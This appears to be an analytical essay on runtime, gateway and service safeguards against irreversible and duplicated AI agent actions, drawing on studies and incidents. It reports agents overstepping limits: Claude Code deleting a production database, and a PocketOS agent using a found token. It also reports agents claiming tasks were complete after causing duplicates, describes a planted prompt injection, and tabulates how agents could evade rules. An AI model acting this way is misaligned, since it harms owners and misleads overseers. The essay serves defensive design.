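*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed much of this two years earlier. It argues that people judge the result of an action more easily than the code that will produce it, so a runtime should let the agent act and have the user check the result afterwards. This is safe only if the user can reverse the action or the possible damage is small. The paper calls the second condition *damage confinement*. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but never give the agent access to their bank account, or might let it read email but not send any.

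They also observe that a runtime's ability to undo an action depends on how much access the system grants. With full control of a database, the runtime can restore an earlier state. Gmail gives it less control, so they suggest saving a local copy of an email before deleting it.

The copy helps only because the mail service lets the runtime read the whole message and may let it put one back. The runtime is building an undo from operations that the service already offers, so it still isn't adding one that the service lacks. If the service hides some of the data, or gives the restored item a new identifier that breaks links to it, the repair is incomplete. If the service accepts an action that no other request can counteract, such as sending the email, the runtime can delay or refuse that action, but it can't reverse it.

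### A cleanup with the wrong list

A runtime can have the whole conversation on record and still go wrong because its picture of the service is out of date. Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, lost his course platform this way in February 2026. He tells the story, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*:

1. He wanted Claude Code to move a new website to Amazon's cloud, AWS, using Terraform. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he put it in the same setup as his course platform, although the agent advised him to keep them separate.
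2. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of the resources it manages. His was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform took the account to be empty and began to create everything again.
3. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent put it in place of the current one, which he didn't notice.
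5. The agent decided that it would be cleaner to delete the duplicates with "terraform destroy". The command deleted everything on the old list, including the live database and its automatic backups.

The database held two and a half years of students' work. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. In Grigorev's account, though, the missing file only led Terraform to create duplicates. The destruction came after the file was restored, because the agent continued as if the file listed only that night's duplicates.

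The conversation included an instruction to delete only what the agent had just created. AWS had the creation date of every resource, so a check that compared those dates with the instruction would have spared the database. Terraform also ran with automatic approval, so Grigorev never had to review a plan that listed his production database.

Grigorev has since changed both his AWS setup and what the agent may do. On AWS, he turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that the database is readable. He also moved the state file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop. The agent may no longer run Terraform commands. Grigorev reads each plan and runs the commands himself, which is less convenient but means that someone who knows which database matters checks each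 plan.

### Services that will never add safeguards

Many services will never offer a preview, a version condition or a grace period. The standard protocol for sending email has none of them, and a small supplier may not have updated its ordering system in ten years. A company that uses such a service can't change it, but can change its own agent runtime. Atomix works with unmodified tools, and its adapters need about 17 lines of code each.

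A runtime can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes and show the owner the queue. It can save a copy before each deletion, where the service allows it, and refuse any order above a certain price. It can also withhold a dangerous tool from the agent, which is often the best choice when the service has no way to limit what a token permits.

The company can do all this in an afternoon, without persuading anyone else, but only for requests that pass through its runtime.

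## Who can stop an action from happening twice?

A company can't always tell whether an action has already happened, even when every request passes through its runtime. Suppose its agent sends a payment processor a request to charge a customer $40, and the runtime reports a timeout after 30 seconds without a reply. The customer may pay $80 if the agent retries, but the company may never get its money if the agent doesn't.

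Researchers have tested where to place safeguards against repeated actions more directly than where to place other safeguards. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li varied the model, the agent runtime and the tool contract separately to see which of them determines whether an agent acts twice.

### What a timeout leaves open

The network may have lost the request for $40. The processor may have charged the card, and the network then lost the reply. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the processor will charge the card a minute from now. The runtime gets the same timeout in all three cases. A server error can be just as ambiguous, since a service can act and then fail before it replies.

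A read-back settles the matter if it shows the charge. An empty result is harder to interpret, because the request may still be running or the list may be out of date. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out how often the action ends up happening after an empty read-back:

| What the caller does next | The first request never ran | It is still running | It ran, but the list is out of date |
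|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | Once | Once | Once |
| Retries with a new key or none | Once | Twice | Twice |
| Does not retry | Never | Once | Once |

They conclude that a retry is justified only if there is proof that the first attempt has ended and can have no later effect, or if the service guarantees that a repeat under the same key will do nothing. They consider any other retry unjustified, even if it turns out well.

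### How an idempotency key works

For the $40 charge, a key would work like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the runtime creates an identifier for this one charge, saves it and sends it with the request.
2. The processor looks for the key in its records. If the key is new, the processor records it, makes the charge and stores the result.
3. The reply gets lost, so the runtime sends the same request again with the same key.
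4. The processor finds the key and returns the stored result without charging the card. If the first request is still running, the processor treats the second as part of it.
5. After a fixed period, the processor deletes the key.

As with a version condition, the processor has to check and claim the key in a single step. Otherwise, if two retries arrive together, it could find the key missing for both. AWS suggests using a database's conditional write for this check. It also advises agents that delegate work to pass on their own key, or one derived from it, so that the processor still recognizes a helper agent's retry as a repeat.

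The caller has to choose the key carefully. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes it from the agent, the type of action, its content and the time period in which it happens. With such a key, a customer who wants to buy two identical tickets within one period might get only one. And if the runtime recomputes the key for a retry that falls in the next period, the processor will treat the repeat as a new purchase. It is safer to give each intended action its own identifier when the agent first decides on it.

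The guarantee also has limits that the tool contract should state. In the contract that Liu and colleagues tested, the service keeps keys for 24 hours, a retry must have exactly the same content as the first request, and adding a key to a retry doesn't help if the first request had none.

### Twelve ways for a request to go wrong

Li's test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In a typical task, the agent bills two or three customers for an invoice and then notifies the finance department. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once.

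In each run, one of twelve faults affects one request. Some are harmless, such as a clear message to try again later. The table shows the four that matter most here, with the share of runs in which agents duplicated an action. The last two columns cover the six strongest models and the two weaker ones.

| Fault | What the agent sees | What has happened | Strong models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
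| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Misleading error | Server error | The service acted | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | Timeout | The request takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | 70–71% |
| Redelivery | Success | The request arrived twice | 74% | 75% |

A ninth model, GPT-4.1, did worse than the other eight, but Li left it out of the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its runs. The nine models came from five companies, and there were 25,930 runs in total. All nine ran in a minimal test runtime, and some also ran in three production runtimes: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI. A ledger recorded every effect, so a double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. This is the right way to count irreversible actions, because the final balance can be correct even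 when the agent has sent a second email.

In Li's study, the strong models almost never repeated an action after a lost acknowledgement because they checked before retrying. Li reports that an earlier study, Sun (2026), found that five models retried blindly about half the time on 81 software engineering tasks unless they had a status query or a stable key. Newer and stronger models may check more often, which could explain the difference, but the tasks also differed, and Li's instructions asked for care.

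When Li removed the sentence asking the agent to act exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a read-back could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. Few people end their requests with such a sentence, so ordinary instructions would probably produce more duplicates than the table shows.

Agents also took no visible extra care with irreversible actions. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an email or a comment without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. Extra care would have made the first rate lower than the second, though the difference may be due to chance.

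### Why checking first is not enough

The strong models' good habit fails when a request is still on its way. Suppose the agent emails an invoice to a customer and the request times out. The mail service's "Sent" folder updates two minutes late, so the agent waits two minutes after the timeout before checking it. The delays in the folder and the late request come from LIMBO, and the other times are invented.

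| Time since the request | If the request never arrived | If the request is late |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The runtime asks for the email | The runtime asks for the email |
| 0:30 | Timeout | Timeout |
| 1:30 | Nothing happens | The service sends the email |
| 2:30 | The folder is empty | The folder is still empty, because it shows only what the service had sent by 0:30 |
| 2:35 | The agent asks again, and the customer gets one email | The agent asks again, and the customer gets a second email |

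In LIMBO, 123 agents waited at least a minute before retrying after a late commit, and all of them created a duplicate. Nearly all made the mistake in the table. They waited for as long as the folder or search index lagged, but started counting from the timeout instead of from the unknown moment when the late request would take effect.

Li proves that no method of checking can avoid this in general. The proof applies to an action without a key, and to any recovery method that uses only what the agent can observe:

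1. Suppose the request never arrived. The only way to finish the task is to send it again, so a method that always finishes has to do so within some time *T*.
2. Now suppose the request is late, by more than *T* plus the lag of the folder. Until the agent retries, it sees exactly what it would have seen in the first case.
3. The method therefore retries here too, and the original request takes effect afterwards. The action has happened twice.

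A method can avoid duplicating an action by never retrying, but then the task stays unfinished whenever the request was lost. It can also avoid duplicates if the service promises that every request will take effect within a certain time or not at all. With a 90-second limit, the agent in the table could check at 3:30 and rely on the result. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

A second proof shows that keys remove the problem if the service acts at most once on each key, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The runtime sends the same request with the same key until the service confirms the action, so at least one request takes effect. The late original, the retries and any copy made by the network all have the same key, so no more than one of them takes effect.

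Li also measured the effects of waiting. Late requests always took 90 seconds in one set of runs and between 40 seconds and two hours in another. A run counts as a success if the agent finished the task without repeating anything, and times are in simulated minutes per run.

| Policy | Success, fixed delay | Time | Success, variable delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
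| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait an hour, then check | not tested | – | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys available on every action | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

Waiting is therefore a good remedy when the delay is short and known, and it even works better than keys as agents actually use them. When delays vary widely, even an hour's wait does worse than a key. The percentages for the variable delay depend on how Li distributed the delays, but any fixed wait will miss the requests that take longer.

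An agent that can't check whether an action happened may be safer than one with an unreliable check. In LIMBO, the strong models duplicated 13% of actions on services with no read-back and about 30% on services with a read-back but no key. They asked a simulated human operator for help in 87% of runs when there was no read-back, but trusted an empty result when there was one. The operator could see the true state and always told the truth, but most companies can't provide such a reliable operator.

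### Putting a key on every action

In LIMBO's ordinary contract, only two of the eleven kinds of action that create something new with each call accepted a key. Li then changed the contract so that all of them did, and left everything else alone. Four models ran under both contracts:

| Fault | Duplicates, ordinary contract | Duplicates, keys on every action |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% |
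| Misleading error | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Partly completed batch | 25% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

Across all faults, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached the keys in 98% of runs without being told to. Agents retried a late commit with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

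The choice of runtime made little difference. With the same models and the ordinary contract, the three production runtimes and the minimal one duplicated actions in 26–30% of runs. When every action had a key, GPT-5.6 Sol caused no duplicates in any of the four runtimes.

Li also calculated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from each factor. For faults that a read-back can resolve, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. So a better model helps prevent duplicates when replies get lost, but does little when requests arrive late or twice.

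Li registered the main hypotheses in advance but added this split, the waiting tests and the keys-on-every-action tests afterwards, so these additions are exploratory. The effect of keys is still easy to believe, since it is large and the second proof predicts it. Its size at real services is less certain, because LIMBO's simulated services handle keys perfectly.

Saltzer and colleagues argued in 1984 that a mechanism for catching duplicates created by an application also catches those created by the network. In LIMBO, agents attached keys mainly to make their own retries safe, but the same keys also reduced duplicates caused by redelivery from 74% to 7%.

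The caller must generate the idempotency key and the service must honour it, and neither can do the other's part. A runtime can't check for an earlier charge and make a new one in a single step on someone else's service, and its keys have no effect if the service ignores them. In LIMBO, the tool for posting to social media has a field for a key, but only one of the tool's four platforms honours the key.

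### Retries below the model

Many programs for calling web services retry failed requests automatically. Li tested a common version, which repeats a request up to three times after a timeout or a server error without telling the model. Success fell from 72% to 50%. Every lost acknowledgement caused a duplicate before the model could check.

Automatic retries are still useful for reading data and for requests with an idempotency key. A company should turn them off for other actions, which may mean changing a library's default setting that nobody deliberately chose.

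A runtime can also retry more carefully. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool call, that works as follows:

1. It sends the request with a key.
2. If the outcome is unclear, it waits briefly and checks whether the intended result is in place. For an invoice, it looks at the number and amount, since a half-written record would pass a simple check that some record exists.
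3. If the result is there, it reports success. If it clearly isn't, the wrapper sends the request again with the same key. If it can't tell, it doesn't retry.

At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% when the agent activated customer accounts, and from 76% to 20% when it recorded invoices. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried finished about 80% of tasks and caused duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with about 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. Each version had only a few runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

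The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, though. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues told the agent without the wrapper to retry without checking or using a key. They also tested only one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. When Li rebuilt the checking step and gave it to stronger models, it made almost no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 77% of runs with or without it, because the model was already checking.

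Li's own wrapper, called the guard, does more. It adds keys where the service accepts them, allows for delays in folders and search indexes, blocks a repeat that nobody can verify, and tells the model when an outcome is unknown. The guard raised the success rate of the weakest model in that comparison, Microsoft's mai-code-1.1-flash, from 59% to 76%.

With GPT-6 Sol, however, the guard raised the rate of duplicates after late commits from 50% to 71%. The guard had output a message that it would check before any retry, and the model then asked the human operator for help in only 3% of these runs, down from 12%. The model relied instead on the guard's check, which couldn't detect a request still in transit. A runtime should probably add keys silently, or report that an outcome is unknown without saying that it will check.

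To test how far any runtime could get, Li let one see requests still in transit, which no real runtime can do. It reached 87% success under the ordinary contract. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from redelivered requests at services that didn't accept a key, where no client can prevent them. When every action carried a key, attached by the guard, success reached 99%.

One experiment gives a reason to let the runtime handle the keys rather than the model. Liu and colleagues told several OpenAI models that a request had timed out and that repeating it with its original key was safe. GPT-5.6 Luna chose that safe retry in all 40 trials. When the prompt also showed an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", the model chose the safe retry in only 10 of 40 trials, used the wrong key in 11 and gave up in 19. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string" instead, it chose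 the safe retry in 39.

The larger models, Sol and Terra, were right every time, and a stray key with a label that suggests using it may be rare in practice. But having ordinary code save the value removes the risk entirely. This also worked for version numbers, which a small model often copied incorrectly.

### Knowing whether it happened

Even without duplicates, the company may not know whether the customer has paid, and agents' reports are a poor way to find out. In 90% of the LIMBO runs in which an agent had duplicated an action, it reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. An owner who read only those reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

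A crash makes the gap wider, because the runtime can lose its own record of what it was doing. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built a runtime that handles an action like this:

1. It checks that somebody has authorised the action.
2. It writes the action to a ledger on disk and marks it as in progress.
3. It sends the request to the service with a key.
4. It saves evidence of the result and marks the action as complete.
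5. After a crash, it looks for actions still in progress. If it has saved evidence, it completes the entry. Otherwise it asks the service what happened, a step called *reconciliation*.

The service may report that the action took effect or that it didn't. If it can't report either, the ledger keeps the action marked as unresolved, and the runtime doesn't assume either outcome.

Xu then interrupted the runtime at chosen points, for instance by killing it just after the service had acted. Xu ran 7,513 trials on a Windows machine and the same number on Linux. In 200 crash and replay trials on each machine, the full runtime never repeated an effect. Three simpler runtimes, with no ledger of actions and no protection against repeats, each repeated an effect in 117.

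Those simpler runtimes lacked the features being tested, so they were bound to do badly. A more informative comparison was a version that kept the ledger and the keys but switched off reconciliation. It didn't repeat any effects either, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

Xu later added trials in which the service's reply got lost or came late. The full runtime repeated an effect in none of its 100 trials, while each simpler runtime did so in 66. In the other 34, the request was to change a case's status only if the case still had its old status, so the service refused the second request. A condition on the current state, like the version numbers used against outdated previews, can therefore stop some repeats without a key.

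If the service stores results, as Li's second proof assumes, a runtime can learn the outcome by resending the request with its key instead of reconciling. But resending also carries out the charge or deletion if it hasn't happened yet, which is fine only while the company still wants it. If the customer cancelled during the outage, or the owner has since noticed that the agent chose the wrong volume to delete, the company needs to find out what happened without causing it. That requires a read-back, which the service has to provide.

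A stored result can also be out of date. Zhu and colleagues point out that the reply to a repeated request may describe what the service did earlier but not the current state. The processor might correctly report that it charged the card, even though somebody has since refunded the money.

Keeping such records slowed the runtime. Xu's full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action complete without saved evidence, so when the disk failed at that moment, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a few irreversible actions a day, but not for every file an agent reads. The trials reused 96 saved model responses from 24 invented cases and ran against a test service that Xu had also built, so the counts don't predict how often real runtimes fail.

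### When nobody can find out

Zhu and colleagues studied what an agent should do when the service has no read-back and doesn't accept keys, or the key has expired. They agree with Li that an empty read-back doesn't justify a retry while the first request may still take effect. Before each step, their system lists every state that fits the evidence and rejects the step if it could do new harm in any of them, however unlikely. The agent can then continue with unrelated parts of the task, wait for better evidence, or hand the problem to a person.

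In 58 matched comparisons with two small models, agents finished the task and could show that it was safely finished in 30 cases when a planning program recommended each step, and in 9 cases without the recommendations. Both conditions used the same safety check, so the gain came from getting more done, not from preventing more duplicates.

An elaborate planner may not be necessary. In a separate test of 37 cases, run without language models, the planner completed 28, as did three simpler methods, including a fixed set of rules. The planner took about 9.5 seconds of computing in total and the rules about 0.14. All four methods started with a complete list of the ways each service might behave, which a real runtime would never have.

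In one of those 37 cases, the action had worked, but the service offered no query that could confirm it. Zhu and colleagues counted the case as unresolved. An agent that reported the action as completed would have been right only by luck. It should report such an action as unresolved and include the request it sent and the outcomes that remain possible, so that a person can phone the supplier or check the bank statement.

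### One wrong deletion

Duplicates are only one kind of irreversible mistake, and these studies are all preprints that used simulated or controlled services. But the keys can do a little more than the tests measured. The agent described earlier deleted the volume "staging-2024", lost the reply and started over from its plan to delete the oldest staging volume, which was now "staging". If the runtime had created one key for that step of the plan and reused it, the provider would have received the same key with a different volume name. Billing in LIMBO follows the convention of the payment company Stripe and rejects a reused key if the request details have changed. A cloud host with the same rule would have refused the second deletion.

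But the runtime has to tie the key to the step of the plan, not to the text of the request. If it computes the key from the volume's name, the second deletion gets a new key and goes through. If the agent names the wrong volume in its first request, the key only ensures that the provider deletes that volume once.

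## What if one of the ends cannot be trusted?

An idempotency key prevents a second charge only if the runtime sends it and the payment processor honours it. Previews, version conditions and the file transfer also need both ends to cooperate. In the file transfer, the programs on both computers are designed to produce a good copy.

Comparing checksums catches accidental errors in a copied file, but it relies on an honest report from the other end. *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2011) gives the example of a person in St. Louis who has a file copied from San Francisco to Boston, then asks both computers for a checksum and compares the two. If the Boston computer deliberately corrupts the file but returns the checksum of the correct version, the checksums match and she may never find out.

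Saltzer and colleagues discuss one case of an end that misbehaves, a program that leaks data. Such a program won't encrypt what it leaks, so they allow the network to encrypt all traffic. This encryption can be crude, with every machine using the same key, provided that the key changes often.

The network's encryption also protects only against leaks to the outside. Every machine on the network has the key, so a program can still pass data to the wrong person inside. Saltzer and colleagues call this encryption "one more firewall" and point out that it doesn't replace encryption by the applications.

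This exception fits the original argument better than it may seem. The program has exact information about what it is sending, which for most functions would be a reason to let it do the job. But here the job is to restrain the program, so the system's owner, who wants the restraint, has to put it where the program can't switch it off.

### From ends to trust

By 2001, the Internet was full of strangers and businesses. In *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, Blumenthal and Clark (2001) observe that the 1984 examples assume the ends cooperate willingly. They list cases where the ends don't, such as spam, attacks and contracts between people who distrust each other. They also describe consumer software as a sort of "double agent" that works for its user while passing information about them to marketers, so some people can't trust even their own computers.

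They keep the end-to-end argument but limit it to functions that the ends can perform correctly, so it doesn't rule out functions that only the network can provide. They also give two conditions for any control point inside a network: the traffic has to pass through it, and it has to be able to read enough of the traffic to make a decision. Encryption between the ends prevents it from meeting the second condition.

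Moors (2002), in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, also asks who is responsible for a function. His main example is congestion. Most computers on the Internet send data using TCP, a protocol that slows down when packets go missing, because missing packets usually mean the network is overloaded. A computer that ignores this convention can take capacity from its neighbours. Moors calls it naive to expect computers on a commercial network to slow down voluntarily. He argues that the network is responsible for serving everybody, so it should enforce the limit itself.

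Trust also explains why programmers often skip the final check that Saltzer and colleagues recommend. Most applications leave error checking to TCP, which doesn't cover the step of writing the data to disk. According to Moors, programmers accept this gap because they trust their own computers. Some military users buy ordinary commercial computers that they can't trust not to leak secrets, so they encrypt the links between the machines, much as the 1984 paper allowed.

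Kempf and Austein (2004), in *The Rise of the Middle and the Future of End-to-End*, call the lack of trust between users perhaps the most important change to the Internet in 15 years. They accept that a third party between the ends can vouch for each side or enforce good behaviour, but warn that it can also impose its own policies, such as censorship. They consider this role acceptable if the ends, and the users in particular, decide which third parties to trust.

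Clark and Blumenthal turn that condition into a new principle they call "trust-to-trust". A function belongs where the application "can be trusted to do its job in a reliable and trustworthy fashion". That place may be far from the user. For example, a mail provider's virus filter can compare messages sent to many people and stop a virus before it reaches a computer with a weakness the owner can't repair. If the user chose the provider, Clark and Blumenthal count the filter as part of the user's own end.

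The new principle is harder to apply than the old one. Naming a fact that a safeguard lacks is enough to show that it is incomplete in the 1984 sense, but whether somebody deserves trust is a matter of judgement, and the people involved may disagree. Clark and Blumenthal make this point when they write that "one actor's end is another actor's middle". A safeguard against irreversible actions also needs information as well as trust, since a trustworthy checkpoint may still lack the information to tell which database the company meant. The place with the most information may not be the one that deserves the most trust.

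### When the agent is the weak end

None of these four texts is about AI agents, but an agent resembles the software that Blumenthal and Clark call a double agent. It works for the company but can act against the company's interests. Somebody may mislead it with an instruction hidden in a web page or an invoice. It may also exceed its task on its own, as the PocketOS agent did when it tried to fix a login problem.

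The runtime around the model is ordinary code, which a hidden instruction can't persuade. But many agents can run commands on the same computer as their runtime, which may let them edit its settings or send requests through another program. How much a rule guarantees depends on what the agent could do about it:

| Where the rule is | How a request could still get past it |
|---|---|
| In the instructions to the model | The model ignores the rule or follows a contrary instruction |
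| In a settings file that the agent can edit | The agent changes the file |
| In runtime code that the agent can't change | The agent sends the request through another program |
| At a checkpoint that controls the agent's network connection | The agent misuses a permitted request |
| In the service | The agent makes a valid request that nobody wanted |

The weaker rules still prevent some mistakes, but the company can't treat a rule as a guarantee if the agent can alter or avoid it. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* likewise argues that a boundary doesn't count as one if you can talk your way past it.

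### A gateway between runtime and service

The fourth row of the table describes a third place for safeguards, besides the runtime and the service. A *gateway* is a checkpoint between the two, outside the agent's control, through which tool calls must pass. Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, explains how one works at Amazon Web Services (AWS), where he is an engineer:

1. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose network controls let it send data only to the gateway.
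2. The gateway gives the agent a set of tools. The agent can't use any others.
3. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway compares the caller, the tool and the details of the request with a set of written rules.
4. If the rules permit the call, the gateway passes it on to the service. Otherwise it refuses.

The first step meets Blumenthal and Clark's condition that traffic must pass through the control point. The gateway can also read the tool calls it receives, which meets the other condition. In the PocketOS case, such a gateway would have stopped the agent's curl request unless the gateway's rules allowed volume deletions.

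Brooker's example is an agent that gives refunds. Suppose the gateway allows only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. The company then knows the most it can lose on any order, even if somebody tricks the agent.

The sample rule in his post is simpler, though, and lets a user called "refund-agent" make refunds of less than 500. With that rule alone, the agent could refund 499 on an order that cost 40, and then do it again. To enforce the fuller rule, the gateway needs the order's price and a record of earlier refunds, which are normally in the shop's own system. The gateway could look them up before each refund, but that leaves the same gap as a version check made separately from the write, so the strict version of the rule belongs in the shop's system.

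### Taking permissions away during a task

Silverlock's paper, which Cloudflare published on its blog, proposes a stricter design. It puts checks both in the runtime and on the network, so that a mistake in one doesn't open the other. It also gives each task its own permissions, which can shrink while the task runs but never grow. Silverlock calls this mechanism the "Trust Ratchet" and illustrates it with an agent that checks a company's accounts every night:

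1. When the task starts, the agent receives permissions for ten minutes. It may fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary to the finance team.
2. The agent fetches the report. The runtime classifies the report as protected and holds it back from the model.
3. The runtime and the network remove the agent's access to the processor and its support desk. Only after both have confirmed the change does the model receive the report.
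4. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, and the runtime refuses. If the agent tries to connect directly, the network refuses too.
5. The agent posts its summary in a fixed format with a status and some totals. The format has no room for free text, so the agent can't hide account details in it.

As in the 1984 exception, the restraint has to be in place before the program has anything to leak. The older remedy made leaked data unreadable to outsiders, while Silverlock's removes the routes through which data could leak.

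Under this design, an agent that has read the report can't contact the support desk, even if it needs to. Someone has to start a new task with new permissions, and the protected data remains restricted in that task too. Silverlock also acknowledges that the design can't stop a leak through an approved recipient whose own systems are compromised, or through an output format that allows too much.

The paper also addresses tokens that an agent happens to find. In its design, each token expires when the task ends and works only with a secret key that the runtime holds and the model never receives. If PocketOS's domain token had worked this way, the agent couldn't have used it with curl unless it had also found the key.

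This protection works only if the service demands proof of the key with each request. In DPoP, the standard that Silverlock suggests, the proof covers the type of web request and the address, but not the contents. If a service receives all its requests at one address, a proof made for a harmless request would look the same as one made for a deletion. The runtime therefore has to finalize the whole request before checking it, and then send exactly that request.

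Both authors' companies sell products that fit the designs they describe. Brooker's post presents AWS's own products for running agents and controlling their tools, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network and computing services Silverlock's design calls for. Neither text reports a test of how many harmful actions its design would stop or how much useful work it would block. The reasoning for a check outside the agent is sound without such tests, but they would help a company decide how much to spend on such a check.

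### What a gateway still doesn't know

A gateway is between the runtime and the service in what it knows as well as in where it sits. Consider again the agent that asks to delete "orders-2" when the owner meant "test-2":

| Fact | Available to the runtime? | Available to the gateway? | Available to the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner asked for | Yes | Only if the runtime passes it on | No |
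| What the agent did earlier at other services | Yes | Yes, if those calls went through it | No |
| Which database the request names | Yes | Yes, if it can read the request | Yes |
| Which servers use that database | Only if it has asked the service | Only if it has asked the service | Yes |
| That another program on the agent's machine has sent a request | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| That somebody elsewhere has used a stolen token | No | No | Yes |

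The fifth row shows the gateway's advantage over the runtime, and the second row shows its advantage over the service. By itself, the gateway has incomplete information about what the owner wanted and what the deletion would destroy. If the runtime forwards the owner's words, a person or a model still has to interpret them and can make the same errors as in any other approval.

A gateway can fully enforce a rule such as "this agent never sends a deletion", because the rule concerns only the agent's requests and every request passes through the gateway. It can't fully enforce "this agent never deletes a database that the owner needs", because that depends on facts held elsewhere. Brooker is right that a company can reason exactly about rules of the first kind. These rules limit what an agent can do, and a company can often choose a limit that makes the worst outcome bearable, but they don't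 establish that any particular action within the limit is correct.

Even a simple limit works only if each tool does only what its name suggests. If a permitted "update settings" tool can also erase data, a gateway that blocks the deletion tool hasn't blocked deletions. Brooker acknowledges this in a footnote but thinks much of the work has already been done, because cloud services are generally built to restrict clients as if they had bad intentions. Those restrictions mainly protect a service and its other customers. They did little for PocketOS, whose agent used the company's valid token on the company's own data.

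A gateway also adds another party to trust. If a company runs its own, it can count the gateway as part of its end, in Clark and Blumenthal's terms, even though the gateway is in the middle from the agent's point of view. If the company rents one, the vendor may handle every request from every agent, and perhaps the tokens for all the services. Clark and Blumenthal warn that a third party can itself become a bigger source of vulnerability. They suggest giving such a party only what its role requires, for example by encrypting the parts of a message that it doesn't need to read. That could work for a gateway that only checks the recipients of emails, but not for one that searches the emails for leaked passwords, which has to read them.

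### When a service misdescribes its tools

The service may be the end that a company can't trust. A runtime decides whether to ask for approval, and whether a retry is safe, based partly on the service's own description of a tool. That description may be false or out of date.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside programs. A program called a *server* offers the tools and can attach four labels to each. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project lists them, with their default values, in a post from March:

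| Label | What it tells the runtime | Value if the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside systems | True |

As the word "hint" in each name suggests, the project doesn't guarantee that the labels describe a tool faithfully. Its specification requires runtimes to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for its C# software library, states that a program should never use an untrusted server's labels to decide how to use a tool.

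The party being checked writes the labels. Suppose the company's runtime requires approval for every call except those to tools labelled read-only. The company adds a server with a tool called "storage report", which has that label. In a later version, the developer makes the tool delete old temporary files too, but forgets to change the label. The runtime keeps running the tool without approval. A dishonest developer could do the same on purpose, and the runtime couldn't distinguish the two cases.

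A false "idempotent" label causes a different kind of harm. If a payment tool has this label but charges the card on every call, a runtime that retries after a timeout may charge the customer twice. In Li's tests, a social media tool had a field for a key that worked on only one of four platforms, which shows that a tool's description can be misleading even when nobody is being dishonest.

A tool without labels is treated as destructive and unsafe to repeat, which is a sensible default. A runtime could apply the same caution to labels from unknown servers by letting them add checks but never remove them, so that falsely labeling a tool as safe would have no effect. A server could still label everything destructive and wear out the people who approve the calls, but that is a smaller problem.

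Blumenthal and Clark faced a similar question in 2001 about labels on web content, such as "advertising". With labels, a checkpoint doesn't have to work out what a message contains, but somebody has to make sure the labels are accurate. Blumenthal and Clark expected that job to fall partly to the law. They noted that the law often acts only after the event, whereas people can examine a technical mechanism in advance. A court may compensate a company that loses data because of a false label, but it can't restore the data.

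Outside reviewers could supply the labels instead. Blumenthal and Clark describe PICS, a system that let third parties rate web pages and let readers choose whose ratings to follow. Its weakness was that a page could change after somebody had rated it. Ratings of tools have the same weakness. A company can review a server's code and keep running that version on its own machines, but the operator of a remote server can change the code after the review.

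The surest protection is to restrict what a tool can do, regardless of its label. If the storage tool needs a token for the company's cloud account, the company can issue one that permits only reading. The cloud host will then refuse the deletion. The company has no such control over a tool that acts only on its developer's own systems. It can first try the tool where mistakes don't matter, such as by sending a test order twice, but a successful test shows only how the tool behaved that day.

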